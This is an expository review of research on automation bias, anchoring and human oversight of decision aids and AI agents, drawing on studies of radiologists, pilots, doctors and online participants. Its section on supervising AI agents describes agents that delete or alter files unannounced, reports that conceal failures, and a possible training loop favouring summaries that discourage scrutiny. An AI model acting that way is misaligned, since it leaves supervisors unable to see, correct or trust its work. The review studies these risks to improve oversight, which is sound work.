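Alberdi and colleagues base their account on their own experiments and earlier research, but do not measure how much each cause contributes. Eye tracking by Taib and colleagues supports the first cause, since readers looked for less time when the AI had missed a cancer, but it can't show whether readers had also become stricter. A hospital would therefore need to find out which cause dominates among its own readers before choosing a remedy. It would also need to weigh gains against losses, because an aid that reduces the risk for the average patient can still increase it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

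### Supervising an AI agent

An AI agent gives its supervisor far more to look at than a mammogram gives a radiologist, with less assurance that the important part is there. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that a supervisor would need to follow the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chooses and the inputs it gives them, the messages between its components, and its output. All this arrives faster than anyone can read it, and some of it changes or disappears. Interfaces instead ask the supervisor to approve one action after another, until many people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

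Omission errors arise when an agent acts without asking. Agents can delete or alter files without announcing it, and their reports can conceal failures. A radiologist can always go back to the image, but an agent's supervisor often knows the work only through the agent's own account, which may leave out the agent's mistakes.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and distinguishes three ways to supervise an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it as it goes. Auditing gives the supervisor time to read the work, but may come too late to stop a mistake from spreading. Monitoring can catch the mistake earlier if the supervisor can keep up.

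Suppose an agent asks for approval 80 times a day, and one request in 400 would do harm. Reading each request properly takes two minutes, so careful review takes 2 hours 40 minutes a day and stops one harmful action in a five-day week. A supervisor who gives each request five seconds finishes in under seven minutes and gets the same result on most days. The cockpit experiment involved the same problem, but here skipping the check saves more time. Careful review may well be worth the time if the one bad request would wipe a customer database, but a supervisor who goes by daily experience will conclude that it isn't.

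Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents are built in ways that make good oversight harder, and that long use then weakens the skills it requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Theirs is a position paper that argues from other people's findings. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues had already taken a stronger position, reasoning that risks to people grow with the control they hand over.

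The evidence is better for the claim about design. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose study Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts leave unchecked whatever the plan and the tests don't cover. They also save a great deal of time, and we can't infer from their use how many errors get through as a result.

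The paper's evidence on the effects of long use comes from research on older automation, studies of people who write and think with chatbots, and developers' complaints that reviewing an agent's work is numbing. One of the chatbot studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is quite different from missing a harmful action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on evidence from automation without AI to show that people overlook problems a system fails to flag. A direct test would follow people supervising agents over several months and compare how many errors they miss at the beginning and at the end. Mitchell and colleagues do not report such a test. Supervisors are likely to lose skill, given what Bainbridge and later researchers found in other kinds of work, but how fast this happens with agents is unknown.

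The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, the most speculative part of its case. Developers often train and evaluate models on signs of user approval. A tired supervisor approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than one full of doubts. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour summaries that discourage scrutiny, and supervisors will have even less reason to look closely. One link has some support, since people prefer and trust chatbots more when the chatbots agree with them. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop in agents, and the paper calls it "potential".

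One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a plan. This difference does make the supervisor's job harder. But people who check less may be responding sensibly to more reliable agents rather than growing careless.

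To tell the two apart, an organisation can use one of the paper's remedies and plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them, much as the 1999 experiment did with its six unannounced events. If approvals speed up and supervisors still catch the planted errors, they have probably learned where to look. If supervisors miss more of the errors each month, they have become worse at supervising the agent because it has improved.

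## Following advice that is wrong

Commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, have several causes. Some people never look at the evidence that contradicts the advice, some look at it without taking it in, and some take it in but give it too little weight. All of them follow the advice, so researchers can't identify the cause just by counting errors.

### Telling the causes apart

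In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) separated the causes with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Engineering students supervised the system, and an aid offered a diagnosis whenever a fault occurred. The students could check most diagnoses against two to four readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the computer recorded which readings each student opened. The researchers had trained the students to identify every fault and warned them that the aid could be wrong.

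In the first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, and the other seven had skipped at least one.

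Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual, as if the readings had agreed with the aid. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in, but they couldn't confirm this from the log.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

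Three of the four who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which is what they would have seen if the aid had been right. They resemble the airline pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had not been there. They may have noticed the low flow, dismissed it, and then remembered a value that fitted their decision. The timing data from the first experiment make inattention more likely, but a test of memory can't fully distinguish between the two explanations.

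The difference matters for assigning blame. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form, in which users don't consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about it and follow the machine anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with a deference that conflicts with the user's duty to exercise judgement. The four students who looked at the evidence without taking it in fit neither description well. They didn't knowingly defer to the aid, and they carried out the check the researchers had taught them, so a rule that users must open the evidence would not have helped them.

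Students in this experiment rarely sided with the machine knowingly, but this may be more common elsewhere. The readings in the simulation unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so a student who took them in had little reason to accept it. When some of a patient's symptoms fit the machine's diagnosis and others don't, a doctor can much more easily give too little weight to those that don't.

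### What one failure changes

Half of the 88 students had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. Two of these 44 (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 (20%) who had not seen it fail. All 88 had received the same warning, so seeing one failure made students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis than the warning alone did.

The effect on checking also lasted longer than the effect on trust. In the two groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92%. Trust in the aid dropped after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students went on checking as thoroughly as before. Surveys of operators' trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

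Students were not more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Among those who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 after 20. The numbers are small, and the sessions lasted a few hours at most, whereas habits at work form over months.

### Pilots and doctors

By the early 1990s, American investigators had cited the improper use of checklists as a factor in several aircraft accidents, and electronic checklists that keep track of skipped items looked like a solution. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) studied their effect on pilots' decisions in a simulator. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and about 75% complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with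 a paper checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine, which suggests that about a third of the pilots who followed the automated checklist would have made the same mistake without it.

Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2023 mammography study. Wrong recommendations from a decision aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. Jovchevski and colleagues warn against concluding that experience protects people in general, since a later study found that experienced pilots made more omission errors.

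Doctors who use language models can read an argument for a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which taught them to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference material and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

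Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor belonged to then scored the answers. They assessed the range of diagnoses each doctor had considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

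Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. Some of that loss came from not receiving correct advice rather than from following wrong advice, since a doctor who spotted all three errors and worked those cases out alone could still score below a colleague who had received correct advice on them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how large each part was. It does show that a 20-hour course did not make doctors immune to a model's errors, but without an untrained group it can't show how much the course helped.

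### Questions chosen so that the AI fails

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026) tested whether people still admit that they don't know something when they have access to AI. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details that this model almost always got wrong.

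In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat with stored answers from the model, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
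|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2, no payment** | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| **Study 2, payment** | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Study 3, no payment** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **Study 3, payment** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Study 4, no payment** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| **Study 4, payment** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, and the results hardly changed. Across the groups without payment, access to AI reduced correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6, close to the 28% of answers that were correct. With AI, average confidence was 75.9, but only 10% of answers were correct.

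Picking questions that the AI gets wrong separates the effect of bad advice from any benefit of good advice. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so both groups should have known about the same amount about films. Wrong advice must therefore have prevented about two thirds of the correct answers that people would have given on their own.

The design is much weaker evidence that people were wrong to rely on the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen the questions because the AI usually got them wrong, and they could reasonably expect a chatbot to know the answers. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but often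 got the others right.

In the groups without payment, a wrong answer had no penalty and a guess could only help, so it was also not an error to stop saying "I don't know". Someone who has never seen *Momo* has no contrary evidence to ignore, so following the AI is not a commission error in the strict sense.

The groups with payment provide better evidence of bias. In Study 3, people who could lose money consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who could not, and gave more correct answers. Both groups had the same advice available and, on average, the same knowledge, so some of the people who followed the AI without payment could evidently have done better by thinking harder. Even with payment, people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents, although anyone could have avoided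 a loss by declining every question.

The experiments can't show how often AI does harm in ordinary use, where most of its answers to such questions may be right. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is mostly accurate. If they do, they would often be better off, because they would have a correct answer instead of none.

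### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions whose answers people can check for themselves. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but arithmetic shows it costs five.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions that each had this kind of tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of them could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting one to others, chosen at random. People without AI got 45.8% right. People with access got 71.0% right on questions where ChatGPT had the correct answer and 31.5% right where it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed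 its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Average confidence was 77% among people with access and 65% among people without.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender": adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over one defined task, as with a calculator. They also propose that AI now works as a third system of thought, alongside the fast intuition and slow reasoning that psychologists already distinguish. The results fit this theory and the older idea of automation bias equally well.

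The 79.8% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Those working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure, though it includes questions on which people never consulted the AI. If the people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as those working alone, their accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they consulted it.

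"Surrender" also describes a state of mind, but the experiment recorded only what people did. Participants rejected the AI's wrong answers nearly three times as often as its right ones (20.2% against 7.3%), so at least some were checking. People with access to the AI got about 51% right overall, more than people working alone, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. In a later experiment, payment and immediate feedback reduced surrender but did not eliminate it.

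People may also follow a machine without thinking it especially reliable. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when the adviser's helpfulness was mixed, participants rated a language model as more persuasive than a person (5.3 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) but only slightly more reliable (4.0 against 3.8).

### Who is more prone

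In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to resist those answers in the first experiment, but scores did not predict who followed the AI in the second.

People who know a little about AI may be more prone to automation bias than people who know a lot. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simulated military task. Participants saw an aircraft for ten seconds or less and judged from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident and become better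 calibrated as they learn more.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey respondents. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this error. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the survey respondents.

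The cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to stick to a first answer. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also all attended an American academy, more of them were men, and they took the test three years later. The researchers think military training and education about AI probably helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

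Neither group in this comparison changed its answers much more often for an AI than for a human analyst, so some of what researchers count as automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure appears to include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it. Only about half of the advice was correct, so otherwise people would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

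Expertise in the task can help people recognise a mistake, provided they look for it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a technology company as they worked on a data-science hiring test for 30 minutes with an AI agent. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions explained that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in for that information. By default, the agent built the stand-in from the same data it then used for the prediction. For example, it might label people with few meetings as likely to leave, and then find that having few meetings predicts leaving. Such a model has a measured accuracy above 90%, but this figure is meaningless because the reasoning is circular.

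Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. Two experts realised that their model was circular, but no novices did. An expert may see near-perfect accuracy as a sign of a problem, while a novice is likely to see it as success. People can therefore also follow a wrong answer because they don't recognise evidence that it is wrong. Training had largely ruled out this explanation for the students in the life-support simulation. A language model that Ma and colleagues used to help grade the work also sometimes missed the flaw.

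The experts averaged 51% on a test of how well they understood their own work, and the novices averaged 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent, and one of them ran out of time before reading what it had produced. Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI more were more confident in the result, but their work was no better. Understanding also took time, and the participants who understood their work best had completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. Because the study had only 20 participants, all from one company, Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

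Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathology professionals with more experience relied less on the AI, though this can also mean that they reject good advice.

### Why the rates differ so much

The share of people who follow wrong advice runs from under 5% to about 80% in these studies. Much of the difference comes from what each percentage measures:

| | Followed wrong advice | Percentage of what |
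|---|---|---|
| **Shaw and Nave** | 80% | Wrong AI answers on questions where people consulted the AI |
| **Engine-fire simulation** | 75% | Pilots with the automated checklist |
| **Manzey and colleagues, first experiment** | 43% | Students meeting the aid's first wrong diagnosis |
| **Manzey and colleagues, second experiment** | 20% | Students meeting the aid's first wrong diagnosis |
| **Kahn and colleagues, public** | 18% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice, after adjustment |
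| **Kahn and colleagues, public** | 9% | Easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong |

The two figures for the public come from the same experiment, and one is twice the other. The highest figure covers only questions where people chose to consult the AI, so it leaves out people who preferred to rely on themselves.

The rates also include different proportions of people who would have been wrong anyway. The proportion was more than half in Shaw and Nave's experiment, a quarter in the engine-fire simulation and one student in 14 in the life-support simulation.

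The task also affects how often people follow wrong advice. In the aircraft experiment, people gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so following wrong advice meant abandoning a judgement they had just made. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the AI before they had thought about the question. Students in the 1999 cockpit experiment had to check instructions while tracking a moving target, and they followed 65% of the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability as another factor that appears to affect the size of the bias.

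Chance explains some of the remaining spread. Two earlier studies used essentially the same life-support task as Manzey and colleagues' experiments, yet 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other. Each participant in Manzey's experiments faced only one critical wrong diagnosis at the end, and the first experiment had 14 people for each version of the aid, so one student's decision could move a group's rate by about seven percentage points.

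## Anchoring on the machine's answer

When a machine's advice is a number, people can accept it, reject it or move part of the way towards it. A pathologist who thinks 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and then sees a program's estimate of 70%, may settle on 55%. Anchoring means that a judgement stays too close to a value or answer the person saw first. It can change someone's answer even if they never decide to trust the machine.

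### Why a first number matters

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

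An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in rising order and 2,250 among those who saw them in falling order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students had time for only a few multiplications, and those who began with 1 × 2 × 3 reached a much smaller number before they had to guess than those who began with 8 × 7 × 6.

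Tversky and Kahneman argued that anchoring happens because people start from the first value, adjust it, and stop too soon. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible would stop at 25% when adjusting up from 10%, and at 45% when adjusting down from 65%. Some later researchers regard stopping early as a reasonable trade of accuracy for time.

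The main alternative explanation, selective accessibility, is that a first value brings to mind the evidence that fits it. A pathologist who wonders whether the tumour share could be 70% looks for dense clusters of tumour cells, and mostly has those clusters in mind when choosing a number. On this account, people can think hard and still end up near the anchor. More time should help if people stop adjusting too soon, but if their evidence is one-sided, they need to look for reasons why the number might be wrong.

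Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a formula for this bias in yes-or-no questions in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and that a person's own evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1. A machine that is right 70% of the time then answers "yes", which favours "yes" by 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the person should multiply the odds, which gives 9 to 7 in favour of "no". The formula represents anchoring by raising the machine's odds to a power greater than one. With a power of two, they become 49 to 9, and the combined odds are 49 to 27 in favour of "yes". An observer who sees only the person's answer can't tell whether they gave the advice too much weight, because that depends on how strong their own evidence was.

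### How far people move, and how far they should

For numerical answers, researchers usually measure the influence of advice by how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The pathologist who goes from 40 to 55 after seeing 70 has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the advice, a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice, 1 if they adopt it, negative if they move away from it, and undefined if it equals their first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors who gave an algorithm's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54.

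A weight of 0.5 does not by itself show a bias. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the best weight for two estimates that are independent and right on average. If *w* is the weight on the advice, the final estimate has an error variance of (1 − *w*)² times the person's variance plus *w*² times the adviser's. This is smallest when

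*w* = person's error variance / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard error, which is roughly the typical size of an error. If the person's standard error is 10 points and the aid's is 5, the best weight on the aid is 100/125, or 0.8. If the person's is 5 and the aid's is 10, it is 25/125, or 0.2. The table shows the standard error of the final estimate in both cases:

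| Weight on the advice | Person's error 10, aid's error 5 | Person's error 5, aid's error 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| **0.2** | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| **0.5** | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| **0.8** | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| **1** | 5.0 | 10.0 |

A person who moves halfway towards an aid's answer would do better to adopt the answer outright if it came from the more accurate aid, and to ignore it if it came from the less accurate one. But a person who doesn't know which aid is more accurate should move exactly halfway.

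People also misjudge their own accuracy. Suppose the person with the standard error of 10 thinks the ratio of their own variance to the aid's is a third of what it really is. They will give the aid a weight of 0.57, and their final error will be 5.2, which is better than averaging the two estimates but slightly worse than adopting the aid's. Bednarik and Schultze find that simple averaging is safer when differences in ability are small or hard to detect.

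The rule also assumes independent errors, which is doubtful when the person and the machine work from the same image. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the best weight on the more accurate aid in the table rises from 0.8 to 1, and the person's estimate adds nothing.

Anchoring can also lead people to give advice a low weight. Someone who has already written down an estimate of 40 may anchor on it and adjust too little when better advice arrives.

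### Pathologists and tumour cells

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 7% of assisted assessments, also measured how far participants moved their estimates towards the program's. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of a pathology staff, and most had more than 15 years' experience. The program was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and often far off on the rest. Participants gave its estimates an average weight of 0.51, meaning they moved about halfway from their first estimate to the program's. A statistical model of their final answers gave similar weights, 0.55 for the person's first estimate and 0.44 for the program's.

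Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring. But the program's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. If the program's errors were also similar in size to the participants', a weight near 0.5 was about right.

Participants gave the program's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They may have been able to tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not to ignore the bad advice completely. However, part of this difference would appear even if nobody looked at the program's number. When the program is closer to the truth than a person's first estimate, any drift back towards the truth is also a move towards the program. Suppose the true share is 50%, a pathologist says 40% on a bad day, and the program estimates 55%. Two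 weeks later the pathologist looks again, without thinking of the program, and says 48%. The formula gives a weight of 8/15, or 0.53.

The 0.51 also comes from a version of the measure that can't be negative. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. Someone who changes their estimate from 40 to 30 after seeing advice of 70 has an ordinary weight of −0.33, but this version gives 0.2. Random changes in either direction therefore count as reliance on the program.

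Participants judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. In those cases, the final answers were off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe but not more frequent. With only 19 such errors in each condition, and their sizes varying widely, the difference in severity could be due to chance.

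People who rely more on a program when they are hurried may also be acting sensibly. The countdown raised participants' average error without the program from 13.6 to 15.3 points, while the program's estimates stayed the same. If 0.48 was the right weight to give the program without the countdown, the best-weight rule, using average error in place of standard error, gives about 0.54 with it, which matches the weight participants used. With the program, their average error under time pressure was 12.2 points, still lower than when they worked alone.

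Participants rated their confidence at 3.6 on a five-point scale with the program and 3.3 without it. They also gave its estimates more weight in cases where they felt more confident with its help. Agreeing with the program may have raised their confidence, or they may have agreed with it because they already trusted it.

### Whether more time helps

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people adjust further when they have longer to think. They gave 47 online workers ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, and asked them to predict whether the student would pass a class. After 15 practice cases, the workers made 36 predictions with an AI's prediction in view. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. In eight cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. The workers disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the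 time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

The extra time therefore seems to have helped people spot wrong predictions without making them reject advice in general. But the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 27 percentage points for the increase between the shortest and longest times.

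In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) objects to calling this a bias. The researchers had told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time and had chosen practice cases that matched this figure, but in the main test its predictions were right only 58% of the time. Workers who believed what they had heard and seen had good reason to follow the AI. Collins also points out that you can't tell from agreement with the AI whether people adjust from an anchor or defer unless they find a clear reason not to, because either group would disagree with wrong predictions more often if they had more time to read the facts.

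In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. When people could also see whether the confidence was low or high, they were better at rejecting wrong predictions that the AI had made with low confidence. Overall accuracy was roughly the same as with other ways of dividing the time. Collins notes that in the conditions where people followed fewer wrong predictions, they also followed fewer right ones. This does more harm than good if the AI is much more accurate than the person, and Collins argues that people more often adjust too little towards a good model's answer than too much.

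The evidence on time pressure is also mixed outside this task. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which time pressure did not significantly affect anchoring in shoppers' price judgements.

### What people see first

If first values have a special influence, it should matter whether a machine's answer comes before or after other information. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people the Amazon descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants then saw an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after four actual reviews. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative, and participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

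On average, the summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 when it came second. Nearly all of this difference came from negative summaries, which lowered ratings by about 1.5 points when first and 0.6 when second. Positive summaries had little effect in either position. The reviews moved opinion equally whether they came first or second.

Wang and colleagues describe the summary as an anchor that reviews can dislodge. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that a summary of reviews adds little once someone has read reviews. In half of the cases, the summary also contradicted the reviews people saw, which gave them a reason to doubt it. The comparison uses the change in rating just after each source appeared, so it doesn't show how much of an early summary's influence remained after people read the reviews. A test of lasting anchoring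 would compare the final ratings of people who saw the same material in different orders.

The effect of position was smaller on a simulated search page. In an experiment for *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed each of 2,004 American adults 12 results on a disputed health topic, such as raw milk or fluoride in water. Most pages also had an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that stressed only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries added no information to the results, yet they moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale compared with pages that had no summary.

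Moving the summary from the middle to the top added about 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms, and only the increase for harms was statistically significant on its own. The summary's position did not significantly affect what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The small effect on attitudes may not be anchoring, since people who stop reading halfway down a page are more likely to have read a summary at the top than one in the middle.

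### Anchoring without trust

Automation bias and anchoring can lead to the same wrong answer, but automation bias usually comes from expecting the machine to be right. An anchored person may examine all the evidence and still end up too close to the machine's number. People can anchor even on a number they have no reason to trust, such as one from a wheel of fortune, so anchoring can also affect people who distrust machines.

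The pathology and student experiments can't separate the two, because participants had reason to think the advice was informative. Separating them requires a number that people have no reason to use. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments that did this. Participants were told that the advice was useless, but they still moved their estimates towards it. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice, and this unintended movement did not depend on how good the advice was.

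In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) presented the same information to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary number. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight than the advice, but still shifted their answers towards them. The weight people gave to advice was related to how confident they felt, but the weight they gave to arbitrary numbers was not, which suggests that they did not regard those numbers as informative. Labelling the advice as human or computer made no difference, so the effect does not seem to be specific to machines.

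The gap between the two conditions roughly measures how much more a number anchors people because they consider it informative. The source's reputation may increase this effect. In *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment run through a prediction app, anchors had an especially strong effect when they were labeled as the app's own predictions. The experiment did not compare different labels on the same number, so the label may not be the whole reason. Xu and colleagues also found that some effects of AI summaries were stronger among people who trusted AI more.

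People also misjudge how much a machine has influenced them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but the summary moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27 to 28%. This is weaker evidence of anchoring than the experiments with useless advice, since a person can learn something from a summary and still find the reviews more helpful.

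A warning that a program is unreliable may therefore reduce deliberate reliance on it without removing all of its influence. A user who means to disregard the program would be safer writing down their own estimate before looking at its answer. The remaining influence does harm only when the program is less accurate than the user assumes or the user's own estimate was already better. It moves the answer toward the correct one when the user distrusts an accurate program too much.

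## Taking over the designers' assumptions

Writing down an estimate before seeing the machine's gives a person some protection against anchoring on its number, but it helps little if they have already accepted the designers' view of what to estimate. Every decision aid contains its designers' assumptions about what matters, which outcomes are possible and what the work is for. Users tend to adopt these assumptions along with the answers. An answer can be correct under the assumptions and still be a poor guide to the situation.

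### How a designer's model reaches the user

In *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman explained how a designer's idea of a product reaches its user. He called the designer's idea of how the product works the design model, and the user's idea the user's model. Designer and user normally never talk, so the user has to work everything out from the system image, which is whatever the product presents, including its controls, displays, manual and behaviour.

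Norman's example was a refrigerator with two controls that appeared to set the freezer and fresh food temperatures separately. The refrigerator had only one cooling unit. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so adjusting the temperature of one compartment also changed the temperature of the other.

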